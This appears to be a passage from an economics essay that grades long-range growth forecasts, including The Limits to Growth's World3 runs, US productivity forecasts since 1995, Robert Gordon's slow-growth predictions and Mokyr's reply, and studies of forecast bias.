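If output grows by 3 per cent a year, a single fourfold cut in pollution per unit of output keeps total pollution below its old level for about 47 years, the time it takes output to quadruple. A cut of 3 per cent every year holds pollution level for as long as the cuts continue. World3 tested the first kind of improvement and the Sussex group tested the second, but neither test shows which kind will occur.

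Meadows and colleagues argued that improvements would run out because the cheap ones come first. They put the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide by 5 per cent and soot and dust by 22 per cent in one American city at $50,000, and the cost of cutting them by 48 and 69 per cent at $26 million. World food production rose by 34 per cent between 1951 and 1966, but annual spending on nitrogen fertiliser had to rise by 146 per cent and pesticide use by 300 per cent.

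These cost curves describe the methods of the time, and new methods can shift them. Bailey reports that federally regulated air pollutants in the United States fell by nearly 60 per cent between 1970 and about 2010, while the economy tripled. Pollution per unit of output therefore fell more than sevenfold, or about 5 per cent a year. Fertiliser use was doubling every ten years when The Limits to Growth appeared, but it only tripled over the next forty.

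The evidence is much less comforting for carbon dioxide. The increase in its concentration since 1900 was 2.7 times as large by 2000 as it had been by 1970. Unlike smog, it spreads around the whole planet and lasts a long time, which makes it closer to the kind of pollution World3 was meant to represent. The economists' objection is therefore strong for minerals, food and local air pollution, where technology did keep improving, but for carbon dioxide it was still, in 2000, a claim about what technology could do later.

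Julian Simon, an economist, and Herman Kahn made a broader attack on the Global 2000 Report in *The Resourceful Earth* (1984). They rewrote its opening summary to predict a world in 2000 that was less polluted, less vulnerable to shortages and richer in most ways. According to *Notes on Julian L. Simon and Herman Kahn, “Introduction”*, a set of American university course notes, they argued that the cost of almost every natural resource had fallen through recorded history. They also expected people's material conditions to keep improving indefinitely, apart from local or temporary problems.

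Simon and Kahn wrote that farmland would not run short "even without new technological breakthroughs". The Global 2000 Report had issued its warning under nearly the same assumption. Both left out breakthroughs but reached opposite conclusions because they disagreed about how much ordinary progress would achieve. Simon and Kahn forecast food prices better, but they relied too much on recent trends in forecasting land use. They cited a 16 per cent rise in arable land over recent decades to dispute the agencies' projection of 4 per cent, and the actual rise was close to 4 per cent.

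### What the later checks can test

Defenders of *The Limits to Growth* reply that its runs were conditional. The team said repeatedly that the graphs were not predictions, and left the vertical scales off them for that reason. Meadows and colleagues compared the exercise to throwing a ball in the air, where anyone can say that it will rise and come down without knowing how high it will go or where it will land. This is a good defence against complaints about dates and quantities, but a weaker one for the book's central claim that population and capital would grow and then collapse under "any number of technological changes". The team had tested only the one-off changes in the table, so it had no basis for a claim that broad.

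Turner compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three of the runs. The standard run was the closest. By 2000 its industrial output per person was 5 per cent too high, an error of less than 0.2 of a percentage point a year, and its food per person was 5 per cent too low. In the run with every technology, industrial output per person was 35 per cent too high (about 1 point a year) and food per person was twice the actual level. Turner called the results "considerable but not complete confirmation" that the world was on the path to overshoot and collapse.

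The model's fit on output and food is good, and better than many critics would have expected. It is weak evidence for collapse, though, because the forces that cause collapse in World3 had hardly begun to act by 2000. Turner estimated that between 76 and 91 per cent of the original stock of fossil fuels remained, and in World3 extraction does not become more expensive until nearly half has gone. Pollution was about three times its 1970 level, at which the model assumes almost no loss of life expectancy. It assumes a 10 per cent loss at forty times the 1970 level.

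The data therefore tested the growth half of the model. A forecaster who extended the trends of 1970, with no theory of limits, might well have been about as accurate. Turner argues that a serious flaw anywhere in the model would have spread through its many links and spoiled the fit, but a flaw in a part that is not yet active can't spread. Errors can also cancel. The model's population figure for 2000 was almost exactly right, although its birth rate was 15 per cent too high and its death rate 40 per cent too high.

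Gaya Herrington repeated the exercise with newer data and the 2004 version of the model. *The Limits to Growth model* (Herrington, 2022) describes the four scenarios she used: business as usual, a second version of it with more resources, comprehensive technology, and a stabilised world. The data fit the second and third scenarios most closely. Growth stops fairly soon in both, but the version with more resources ends in a collapse caused by pollution, while comprehensive technology leads to a milder decline.

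The best-fitting scenario had changed since Turner's study. The technology run, which had looked far too optimistic in 2000, was now among the closest, though the model had also changed. Herrington noted that the differences between scenarios were often still small. Her results support the modest claim that the world is not following the stabilised path, but they can't show whether technology will prevent a collapse.

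In 2023, Arjuna Nebel and colleagues instead adjusted World3's parameters to fit the data better. The model still overshot and collapsed, with most of the peaks somewhat higher and a few years later, which shows that the original collapse did not depend on badly chosen parameters. But recalibration doesn't resolve the economists' objection to how the model treats technology, because it leaves the model's structure unchanged.

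The decisive data will come when the model's paths separate. In the recalibrated version, decline starts within about a decade of 2023. Under Turner's lower estimate of energy resources, extraction would begin to take noticeably more of the world's capital around 2030.

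## American productivity forecasts from the internet boom to today

Forecasts of American labour productivity (output per hour worked) are much easier to check than World3's forecast of collapse. Official and private economists have published long-run forecasts nearly every year since the mid-1990s, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports actual productivity every quarter.

American productivity, usually measured for private business outside farming, grew slowly from the early 1970s until 1995. Syverson (2026), an economist at the University of Chicago, puts growth at nearly 3 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004, when companies were putting computers and the internet to work, and at about half that in the 2010s. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), productivity grew 1.5 per cent a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019 and 2.3 per cent a year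 since, compared with an average of 2.2 per cent since 1947. Forecasters did not foresee the boom that began in 1995 or the slowdown that followed.

### What forecasters expected in 1995

In *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (2004), Edge, Laubach and Williams collected the long-run forecasts published at the start of each year by CBO, the president's Council of Economic Advisers, and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which averages the views of several dozen private economists.

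| Forecast made early in | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Professional forecasters | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Forecasts of productivity growth in 1995 were close to the average since the early 1970s. In 1997 the economist Alan Blinder, a recent vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, put trend productivity growth at 1.1 per cent a year, the average of the previous 23 years. Forecasters then added about 1 per cent a year for the growing workforce and got long-run GDP growth of 2 to 2.5 per cent.

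Forecasters had a good reason not to expect more from computers. Companies had been buying them for decades with little visible effect on productivity, a puzzle that economists in the late 1980s called the productivity paradox. Productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s, so a forecast of a computer boom made in 1985 would have been wrong for ten years.

Productivity then boomed, growing by over 2.8 per cent a year in the decade ending in 2005 (Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock, 2020). The forecasts of 1995 were too low by at least 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points a year, so after ten years output per hour was some 13 to 17 per cent higher than they had implied. Almost all of the technology behind this growth was already known in 1995. The personal computer was nearly twenty years old, and the web was open to the public.

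### Four surprises in a row

Forecasters' reactions to the boom can be seen in their predictions of GDP growth for the coming year. Krane (2003), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, examined five sets of these predictions, made by the Federal Reserve's policymakers, the White House, CBO and the private economists in two surveys. The predictions were accurate in the early 1990s. Between 1992 and 1995 they averaged 2.7 per cent, and actual growth averaged 2.6 per cent.

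Growth forecasts made at the start of each year from 1996 to 1999 averaged about 2.2 per cent, but the economy grew by 4.4 per cent a year on revised figures. Compared with the figures available soon after each year ended, the forecasts were 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points too low on average. All five forecasters were too low in all four years, though none of them had missed in the same direction four years running between 1980 and 1995.

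In the late 1990s, private forecasters repeatedly treated unexpectedly fast growth as temporary. In the first half of 1998 the economy grew about 1.4 points faster than they had expected, but they raised their forecast for the second half by only 0.3 of a point. At the start of 1999 they still expected growth of about 2.5 per cent. They also thought outside events, such as the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and the Russian default of 1998, would slow the economy.

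Krane shows that since the early 1980s forecasters had normally changed their view of the next few months when new data arrived and left their longer-run view almost alone. This usually works, because most surprises fade. He concludes that forecasters followed their usual practice in the late 1990s, when the economy was behaving unusually. That is a fair defence of any one year's forecast, but forecasters kept returning to a trend of 2 to 2.5 per cent, so an error in the trend reappeared in the forecast every year.

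In late 1999 and early 2000, forecasters raised their estimates of long-run US GDP growth to about 3 per cent, and by early 2001 most had raised them slightly further. Output growth fell sharply in the second half of 2000, and a recession began in March 2001.

### Why a change of trend takes years to see

The long-run trend in productivity growth is hard to see because growth varies so much from year to year. Edge and colleagues report that the typical yearly swing is about as large as the changes in trend growth in the 1970s and 1990s, which were roughly 1.5 percentage points each.

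Suppose trend growth is 1.5 per cent a year, and luck typically moves a single year's growth by 1.5 points in either direction. The trend then rises to 3 per cent, and the economy grows by 3 per cent in the first year. Under the old trend, growth would be that high or higher about one year in six, so a sensible forecaster hardly reacts. After four years averaging 3 per cent, the chance of luck alone producing an average that high is about 1 in 40. Even 1 in 40 overstates the case for a new trend, because someone who has watched the figures for decades has had many chances to see a lucky run.

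Edge and colleagues use a simple rule, known to statisticians as a Kalman filter, for how a forecaster should learn in this situation. The forecaster starts with an estimate of the trend and adjusts it each year by a fixed fraction of the surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (this year's growth − old estimate)

The right fraction depends on how much the trend itself usually moves. By their formula, 0.115 is correct if the trend typically moves about an eighth as much in a year as the noise does. If the trend moves more than that, a forecaster should react more strongly.

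Apply the rule to the example, and leave out the noise so that growth is exactly 3 per cent every year.

| Years after the trend rises from 1.5% to 3% | Estimated trend |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67% |
| 3 | 1.96% |
| 5 | 2.19% |
| 9 | 2.50% |

The forecaster's estimate takes between five and six years to close half the gap to the boom's growth rate. After nine years, about as long as the actual boom lasted, the estimate is still half a percentage point too low. It is also at its highest then, so if the boom ends that year, the forecaster is most optimistic just as growth slows.

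When Edge and colleagues applied the rule to the data available at the time, it gave 1.3 per cent in 1995, 1.0 in 1997, 1.9 in 2000 and 2.6 in 2004. The private forecasters' average turned up and down in the same years. Economists estimate the trend in many different ways, some of them elaborate, but together their forecasts closely matched a simple extrapolation of the trend, slowly corrected for recent experience.

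Inaccurate early data made the forecasts worse. In January 1997 the official figures put productivity growth at 0.2 per cent for 1995 and 0.7 per cent for 1996, so the start of the boom looked like a slump. Two years later, statisticians had raised the 1996 figure to 2.5 per cent. If forecasters had had the corrected figures from the start, the rule would have given 1.7 per cent in both 1995 and 1997, and 1.9 per cent in 2000. Bad data therefore explain why forecasts drifted down at first, but good data would have raised them only a little by 2000.

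Part of the jump in growth forecasts in 2000 came from a change in how the government calculates GDP. The change, made in late 1999, raised measured growth by 0.4 percentage points for 1987 to 1994 and by 0.2 points for 1995 to 1998. Private forecasters said it accounted for about 0.2 points of the 0.7-point rise in their long-run forecasts over a year.

An estimate that reacted faster would not have solved the problem. When Edge and colleagues nearly doubled the weight, to 0.219, their estimate still fell to 0.8 per cent in 1997, when the boom was already under way, and reached 3.2 per cent in 2004, shortly before the boom ended.

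A generation earlier, forecasters were similarly slow to recognise a slowdown. The Council of Economic Advisers lowered its estimate of trend growth from 2.8 per cent in 1970 to 2.4 in 1974, 2.1 in 1977 and 1.5 in 1979. Productivity growth had slowed sharply by 1973, so the Council took about six years to recognise the full extent of the slowdown.

### Extending the boom

By the early 2000s, many economists believed that information technology had begun a lasting period of faster growth. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a discussion paper from Australia's central bank, notes that opinion about long-run growth had swung quickly between very different views. It infers that the trend changes often, that economists struggle to identify it as it happens, or both.

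The forecasts of 2001 held up fairly well. Productivity kept growing through the recession and after it, by 4.8 per cent in 2002 and 4.2 per cent in 2003 on the figures available in early 2004. If we add two more years at the boom's pace and five at half of it, growth from 2001 to 2010 averages roughly 2.4 per cent a year, close to the 2.3 to 2.7 per cent that forecasters had expected. Forecasters had raised their forecasts late, but the boom lasted several more years, which made up for the weak ones that followed.

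Forecasters in 2004 expected productivity to grow by 2.1 to 2.6 per cent a year. It grew by about 1.4 per cent a year after 2005, so their forecasts were 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points too high. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that American GDP would have been about $4.2 trillion, or roughly a fifth, higher at the end of 2019 if productivity had kept growing at the pace of the boom.

In 1995 these forecasters missed a boom from a technology already in use, and by 2004 they expected the boom to last. They made both errors because they estimated the trend from recent growth, but it is hard to see what they should have done instead. Knowing more about computers would have helped only if they had also known when companies would learn to use them well and when the gains would run out. The technology kept improving after 2004, yet productivity growth halved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point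 out that an ordinary smartphone now offers more information and services than a billionaire could get in the 1990s.

Syverson offers one reason why the timing is so hard to predict. A company that adopts a general-purpose technology has to spend resources on retraining people and redesigning its work. The national accounts don't count the result as output, so measured productivity is too low at first. Later, when the company benefits from the reorganisation, the accounts don't count it as an input either, so measured productivity growth is too high. In work with Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, he found that the period of understatement can last well over a decade. If computers followed this pattern, forecasters who trusted the official figures would have underestimated the technology before 1995 and overestimated it during at least part of the boom.

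### Robert Gordon's case for slow growth

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, raised his estimate of the productivity trend from 1.85 per cent in 1999 to 2.25 per cent in 2000 and 2.5 per cent in 2003. A decade later he was the best-known pessimist about American growth.

In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, Gordon (2012) begins by observing that there was hardly any growth before 1750. British output per person rose by about 0.2 per cent a year between 1300 and 1700. He argues that the last 250 years might therefore be a unique episode, and that economists are wrong to assume that growth goes on for ever.

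Robert Gordon divides growth since 1750 into three industrial revolutions. Steam engines, cotton spinning and railways came between 1750 and 1830. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, and running water with indoor plumbing came between 1870 and 1900, and he credits them with most of the fast productivity growth from 1890 to 1972. Computers and the internet, which he dates from 1960, revived productivity growth only briefly, between 1996 and 2004. Much of the gain from replacing clerks with machines had come in the 1970s and 1980s, and in his view the devices invented since 2000 are mostly for entertainment and communication.

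Many of the great improvements could happen only once. Nobody travelled faster than a horse or a sailing ship until 1830. Speeds then rose until the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958, and airliners have since slowed down slightly to save fuel. Central heating and air conditioning keep homes at a comfortable temperature all year, so no further gain is possible there. Running water ended the need to carry water by hand. In 1885 the average housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of it.

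To show how much the older inventions matter, Gordon asks audiences whether they would rather keep only what was invented up to 2002, or keep everything invented since but give up running water and indoor toilets. The Bush Center's *Gordon's Challenge to Growth Believers* reports that audiences laugh because the choice is so easy.

The thought experiment is weaker evidence than it seems because it compares ten years of inventions with one of the most useful things people have ever made. Almost any decade would fare badly in that comparison, including some with fast growth. The once-only argument has a similar weakness. The railway could also replace the horse-drawn coach only once, yet growth continued after 1900 because other inventions followed. Gordon's conclusion therefore also depends on the claim that new inventions have smaller effects than the old ones. His best evidence for this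 is slow productivity growth since 1972, apart from the eight years of the internet boom.

His own figures show that American growth was slow from 1906 to 1928, when electricity, cars and plumbing were spreading fastest through the cities, and very fast from 1928 to 1950, a period that included the Depression and the Second World War. He calls the slow period a puzzle and suggests that it may reflect poor measurement. If a great invention can spread for twenty years without raising measured growth, slow measured growth is weaker evidence that the inventions of the time are minor.

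### Headwinds and growth rates

Most of the slowdown Gordon forecasts comes from six "headwinds" rather than from technology: an ageing population, stagnating education, rising inequality, competition from low-wage countries, the cost of dealing with environmental problems, and household and government debt. He assumes that innovation continues at the pace of the two decades before 2007, and then subtracts the effect of these headwinds. In *The turtle's progress*, Gordon (2014) reduced the list to four (demography, education, inequality and government debt) and stated that growth would be slow for 25 to 40 years because of them and "not because of a slowdown in technological growth".

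Robert Gordon's forecasts changed from one publication to the next. In 2006 he forecast that output per person would grow by 1.4 per cent a year from 2007 to 2027. In 2012 he wrote that headwinds were dragging growth down to half or less of the 1.9 per cent a year that America had averaged since 1860. He also drew a curve, which he called a "provocative fantasy", on which growth falls to 0.2 per cent by 2100. On that curve income per person rises from $44,800 in 2007 to $87,000 in 2100, in 2005 prices, an average of 0.7 per cent a year. He wrote that consumption among the bottom 99 per cent of earners could grow by less than 0.5 per cent a year for decades.

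In his 2014 paper *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, Gordon forecast that labour productivity would grow by 1.3 per cent a year and output per person by 0.9 per cent over the 25 to 40 years after 2007. In his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, he lowered these forecasts to 1.2 and 0.8 per cent for 2015 to 2040.

Gordon extrapolated a trend for technology, as the forecasters of the 1990s had done, but he chose different years. He thought that the slow decades after 1970 were normal and the fast ones before were the exception, because of his argument about great inventions. The headwinds are more predictable than inventions, since anyone can count the baby boomers who will retire. An ageing population lowers average income by reducing the hours worked per person, while inequality mostly changes who receives the income. Inequality can therefore explain slow growth for the bottom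 99 per cent, but it has no automatic effect on the average.

### Mokyr's reply

Gordon's best-known critic was Joel Mokyr, an economic historian in the same department who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. Mokyr answered Gordon in several essays, including *The Next Age of Invention* (2014). He argued that economists cannot foresee the next inventions, so their failure to think of one as important as electricity is no evidence that none will come.

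He also gave reasons to expect more inventions. Science advances when its instruments improve, as it did in the seventeenth century after the invention of the telescope and the microscope, and scientists now have far better instruments in computers, lasers and gene-sequencing machines. Inventors can also search easily for what others already know. If the easy inventions are gone, better tools may make the harder ones possible. He added that statisticians designed GDP for an economy of steel and wheat, and that it misses much of what people get from information technology.

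Gordon replied that people have foreseen inventions quite well. He cited Jules Verne, who in 1863 described a future Paris, and a 1900 *Ladies' Home Journal* article that anticipated air conditioning and worldwide telephone calls. These examples are weak evidence because he chose them in hindsight. The same article predicted that the letters C, X and Q would disappear from the everyday alphabet. When Wise and Albright checked whole sets of predictions, fewer than half had come true.

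In his book, Gordon expected future progress from medicine, small robots and 3D printing, big data and artificial intelligence, and driverless vehicles, but he judged that none of them would raise growth much. This part of his argument is a forecast based on known technologies, so Mokyr's objection fully applies to it.

The objection is weaker against the growth rates themselves. Gordon took his pace of innovation from the decades before 2007, which included many inventions that nobody had foreseen, such as the web, so his forecast allows for unknown inventions at roughly that pace. Mokyr shows that a faster pace is possible and gives some reasons to think it likely, but he offers no growth rate that could be tested against Gordon's. Poor measurement of GDP can explain a slowdown only if the measurement has got worse, because GDP also missed much of the value of earlier inventions such as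 running water and electric light.

### Scoring Gordon to 2026

Gordon's forecasts cover productivity in the whole economy (Gordon 2018), which usually grows more slowly than the Bureau's measure of productivity in private business. For the boom from 1996 to 2004, Gordon puts growth at 2.63 per cent, compared with nearly 3 per cent on the business measure. Subtracting 0.3 to 0.4 of a percentage point from the business figures therefore makes them roughly comparable with Gordon's.

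| Growth per year | Gordon's forecasts of 2014 and 2016 | Outcome before 2019 | Outcome since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity, whole economy | 1.2–1.3% | about 1.1–1.2% (2007–19) | about 1.9–2.0% |
| Output per person | 0.8–0.9% | about 0.6% (2006–16) | well over 1% |

Gordon's 2014 productivity forecast was almost exactly right up to 2019, and at most 0.2 of a percentage point too high. The test is only partly fair, since he already knew how the first seven years of the period had turned out, but few other forecasters had drawn the same conclusion from them. Forecasters in 2004 had expected growth of more than 2 per cent and were far off.

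Gordon was also too optimistic about output per person. In *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?* (2018), he calculates that GDP grew by 1.4 per cent a year from 2006 to 2016, measured between quarters with the same unemployment rate, compared with 3.2 per cent from 1970 to 2006. The population grew by about 0.8 per cent a year, so output per person grew by 0.6 per cent. In 2006, before the financial crisis, he had forecast that output per person would grow by 1.4 per cent a year, which was 0.8 of a point too high over the first decade. Only about half of the slowdown in GDP growth came from productivity, and the rest came from slower growth in hours worked. He had expected hours to grow more slowly but underestimated the effect.

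Since the end of 2019 his forecasts have instead been too low. Business productivity has grown by 2.3 per cent a year, or perhaps 1.9 to 2.0 per cent for the whole economy, which is 0.6 to 0.8 of a percentage point more than he forecast. Output per person has also grown faster than he forecast. Business output has risen by 2.7 per cent a year, and even after allowing for population growth and for the slower-growing parts of the economy that this figure excludes, output per person must have grown by well over 1 per cent a year.

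The cause of the change is uncertain. Measured productivity rose and then fell during the pandemic, which Syverson thinks was mostly a statistical distortion. Since mid-2022 it has grown by about 2.2 per cent a year. He notes that the acceleration began when AI investment was still small and unusually many people were changing jobs and starting businesses. Carollo and colleagues likewise conclude that the pickup mostly predates generative AI. If they are right, the gap that has opened since 2019 is not yet an example of the kind of unforeseen invention Mokyr described.

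Gordon's forecast runs to about 2040 and may also prove more accurate by then. From 2007 to 2026, productivity on his measure grew by about 1.4 to 1.5 per cent a year, only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points above his figures. The record since 2019 is also short. If growth varies from year to year as much as in the earlier example, growth as fast as that since 2019 would occur by luck about one time in nine over a period of this length, even if the trend were as low as he says. A forecaster who began with a trend of 1.5 per cent in 2019 and followed the rule of Edge and colleagues would now put it at just under 2 per cent.

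The productivity data are still being revised, as they were in 1997. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its estimate of productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year, mainly because Americans had worked fewer hours than it had estimated. In November it reported that productivity had risen 2.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter, and a month later it raised this figure to 2.4 per cent.

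CBO has allowed for AI more quickly than it did for new technology in the 1990s, when it raised its long-run forecast substantially only after several years of faster growth. Its 2026 baseline was the first to include an allowance for AI, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*.

Gordon has put money on the outcome in a friendly bet with Erik Brynjolfsson, which they registered on the website Long Bets (Marketplace, *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*, 2025). According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Brynjolfsson wins if productivity grows by at least 1.8 per cent a year through the 2020s, and Gordon pointed out that it had averaged only 1.1 per cent in the 2010s. On the Bureau's business measure, Brynjolfsson is well ahead. Gordon would win only if growth averaged less than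 about 0.8 per cent a year from now until the end of 2029.

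## How the forecasts compare

The table compares the main forecasts. Growth rates are in per cent a year and are for output per person unless the table gives another measure. The gap is the forecast minus the outcome, so a plus sign means the forecast was too high. Hansen never forecast a growth rate, so his entry is the rate at which he thought output per person had been rising. The outcome for the Paley Commission comes from Cooper's figures for 1972.

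| Forecast | Horizon | Assumption about technology | Forecast growth | Actual growth | Gap | Main thing missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes, 1930 | 2030 | Long trend continues | 1.4–2.1 | 2.2 (US, to 2022) | −0.4 from the middle | New things to want, so hours stayed long |
| Hansen, 1938 | None given | No great industry beyond those in view | 1.5 | 2.2 (1929–2007) | −0.7 | The baby boom, large post-war government |
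| Paley Commission, 1952 | 1975 | Trend for output, known methods for materials | 1.8 | 2.2 (to 1972) | −0.4 | Rising demand for durable goods |
| Knowles, 1960 | 1975 | Past trend, without another depression | 4.7 (total output) | 3.3 | +1.4 | Slower growth in the 1960s, then recession |
| Resources for the Future, 1963 | 2000 | Trend in output per worker | 2.2 | 2.2 | About 0 | The end of the baby boom |
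| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | 2000 | Post-war trend | 3.0–3.7 | 2.2 | +0.8 to +1.5 | The slowdown after 1973 |
| *The Limits to Growth*, 1972 | 2100 | Growth trend, with one-off improvements against limits | Growth, then collapse | Still growing in 2000 | Under +0.2 to 2000 (industrial output) | Steady progress in food, minerals and clean air |
| Global 2000 Report, 1980 | 2000 | Existing pace, no breakthroughs | 1.8 (world) | About 1.2 | +0.6 | Cheaper food |
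| US forecasters, 1995 | About 10 years | Trend since the early 1970s | 1.2–1.6 (per hour) | Over 2.8 | −1.2 to −1.6 | The gains from computers |
| US forecasters, 2001 | About 10 years | Trend, revised for the boom | 2.3–2.7 (per hour) | About 2.4 | −0.1 to +0.3 | When the boom would end |
| US forecasters, 2004 | About 10 years | Boom mostly continues | 2.1–2.6 (per hour) | About 1.4 | +0.7 to +1.2 | When the boom would end |
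| Gordon, 2014 | 25–40 years from 2007 | Slow pace since the 1970s | 1.3 (per hour) | 1.4–1.5 (to 2026) | −0.1 to −0.2 | Faster growth since 2019 |

Four of the twelve forecasts were too low by 0.4 points or more, four were too high by 0.6 or more, and the other four came within about 0.3. As a group, the forecasters leaned towards neither pessimism nor optimism.

Annual gaps between forecast and actual growth make the longest forecasts look more accurate than they were, because small gaps compound. After 92 years Americans were almost 50 per cent richer than the middle of Keynes's range implied. The 1995 forecasts missed by three or four times as much each year, but only for a decade, and output per hour ended 13 to 17 per cent higher than forecast.

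### Frozen methods, known inventions and trends

None of these forecasters assumed that technology would stay completely fixed. They came closest in their forecasts of materials, energy and food, where they allowed for little beyond the methods they knew. They usually overestimated how much of a resource people would need or the price they would pay for it.

Engerman describes an earlier forecast, from 1865, in which the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that Britain's limited coal would check its progress within a century. Britain did lose ground to other countries at about the time he expected, but for other reasons, and Engerman finds the forecast hard to grade. Fifty years later Jevons's son put the date up to 200 years away, because Britain had turned out to have far more coal than anyone had thought. In the 1830s Charles Babbage, who designed an early computing machine, had also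 supposed that coal might run out, but he expected people to invent other sources of heat long before then. His general expectation held up, although oil and gas largely replaced coal, rather than the power from the sea he had suggested.

Only Hansen based a forecast of total output on known industries, and the stand-in rate for his forecast is 0.7 percentage points too low. This is weak evidence that such forecasts tend to be too low, because he was also wrong about births and public spending. A better reason to expect low forecasts is that the gains from any finite list of industries eventually run out.

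Most of the others extrapolated a trend, and the size of their errors depends a good deal on which years they took it from. Keynes, the Paley Commission and Resources for the Future used rates close to a long-run average, and their forecasts of output per person were wrong by 0.4 of a point or less. Kahn and Wiener extended the post-war boom, the forecasters of 1995 extended the slow years since the early 1970s, and those of 2004 extended the boom that had begun in 1995. These three groups missed by 0.7 to 1.6 points. The short horizons of the 1995 and 2004 forecasts explain part of the difference. But Kahn and Wiener looked 33 years ahead and still missed by about a point, so their choice of years must have mattered too.

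A forecast of 2 per cent annual growth in American output per person, made in 1952, 1963 or 1967, would have been about 0.2 percentage points too low each time. It would have been much more accurate than Kahn and Wiener's forecast and slightly more accurate than the Paley Commission's.

The rule then failed from 2006 to 2016, when output per person grew by only 0.6 per cent a year, 1.4 points below the long trend. Many economists had expected growth above the trend. In Equitable Growth's *Is Growth Getting Harder?* (2013), the economist Brad DeLong recalls thinking in the early 2000s that growth in income per person might settle at 2.5 to 3 per cent a year.

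Over the same decade, Gordon's forecast of 0.9 per cent in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* was only 0.3 of a point too high. Until 2019 he was more accurate than the optimists, so pessimists about invention are not always wrong. But he too had extrapolated a trend, and he did better because the slow years he chose were followed by more slow years. The forecasters of 2001 were also lucky in their timing.

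### Famous forecasts and ordinary ones

Twelve well-known forecasts are not a random sample because, as Engerman points out, people criticize inaccurate forecasts but rarely remark on accurate ones. A list of famous forecasts will therefore contain too many large errors and too many bold claims that the trend was about to break, but few of the routine projections that finance ministries and banks publish every year. A complete set of forecasts, collected by someone who did not know how they would turn out, would better show whether long-range forecasts are generally too high or too low.

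Fogel judged the forecasts made at the end of the Second World War "uniformly too pessimistic", and not only about American unemployment. Economists did not foresee the growth of East and South-East Asia, and even in the 1970s many thought it was a fluke. Between 1950 and 1999 output rose 16-fold in Japan, 26-fold in China, 39-fold in South Korea and 47-fold in Taiwan, compared with 5-fold in the United States. Gunnar Myrdal argued in his 1968 study of Asia that India's asceticism would make high growth hard to sustain, but India's output rose 8-fold. Others feared that food production would fall behind population, but calories per person rose by 24 per cent between 1961 and 2000 while the world's population doubled.

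Fogel also recalled what Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income accounting, used to tell his students. Economists in 1850 wrote that the progress of the past decade had been too great to continue, and economists at the end of the century wrote the same about the past fifty years. Kuznets said science fiction writers came closest to an accurate forecast, but even they were too pessimistic. Jules Verne recognised that people might reach the moon but could not conceive of the technology that took them there.

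Kuznets's remark helps counter the view that progress must be about to stop, but it is an anecdote about a few writers he chose in hindsight. Verne was also wrong about how people would do something, which is weak evidence about whether he was too gloomy about growth. Some of the worst predictions on Kahn and Wiener's list were inventions that sound like science fiction, such as months of human hibernation.

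Fogel's own sample has a similar problem. To measure the debate, he counted articles that mentioned "secular stagnation" in JSTOR, an archive of academic journals, and found 65 from the 1940s and 59 from the 1950s. A search for that phrase will mostly find discussions of pessimism. He also gives examples of the opposite error. In the 1960s and 1970s economists guessed when Soviet income per person would overtake America's, and in the 1980s they did the same for Japan. Both guesses assumed that fast growth would continue, and it did not. So the word "uniformly" fits the forecasts made around 1945, but not those of the next forty years.

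In more systematic samples, long-range forecasts have instead tended to be too high. Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys professional forecasters, publishes their average forecast of growth six to ten years ahead. In an article for the IMF, Kose, Ohnsorge and Sugawara studied these forecasts from 1998 to 2018 for 38 countries that produce about 90 per cent of world output. They report that the long-range forecasts were on average 1.2 percentage points a year too high, and forecasts three years ahead were 0.7 points too high. World growth was lower than forecast ten years earlier in every year from 2008 to 2018 except 2010.

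These forecasters were also most optimistic just before the financial crisis. Their average long-range forecast of world economic growth rose from 3.0 per cent in 1998 to 3.4 per cent in 2007, and fell afterwards. In 2010 they expected growth of 3.3 per cent in 2020, but by 2018 their long-range forecast was 2.5 per cent. Productivity forecasters in the United States had raised and lowered their estimates in much the same way.

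Morikawa's *How often do economic forecasters get it right?* tested economists' growth forecasts for Japan. A government survey in 2006 and 2007 asked every member of the Japanese Economic Association and about a hundred private forecasters how fast the economy would grow over the next ten years. The 608 replies were on average 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points too high. The government forecast growth of 2.2 per cent a year for 2005 to 2015, and the actual rate was 1.3 per cent.

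Morikawa left out the crisis years of 2008 and 2009 because respondents had been told to assume no major shocks. This is fair, but perhaps slightly generous to the forecasters, since it removes the fall in output but keeps the recovery that followed. Academics were 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points less optimistic than private forecasters. Specialists in macroeconomics and growth were about 0.2 percentage points less accurate than other economists. Morikawa suggests that they were more used to seeing statistics from the high-growth years and the government's optimistic outlook.

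### Reversion to the mean

Forecasters tend to overestimate how long a country's fast growth will last. Ho and Mauro (2016), in *Growth—Now and Forever?*, measured this with data on 142 countries from 1950 to 2010. They estimated how well a country's growth per person in one decade predicts its growth in the next:

next decade's growth = 1.26 + 0.31 × last decade's growth

A country that grew by 6 per cent a year would be expected to grow by about 3.1 per cent a year over the next decade. Past growth is a weak predictor, though, and accounts for only about 11 per cent of the differences between countries.

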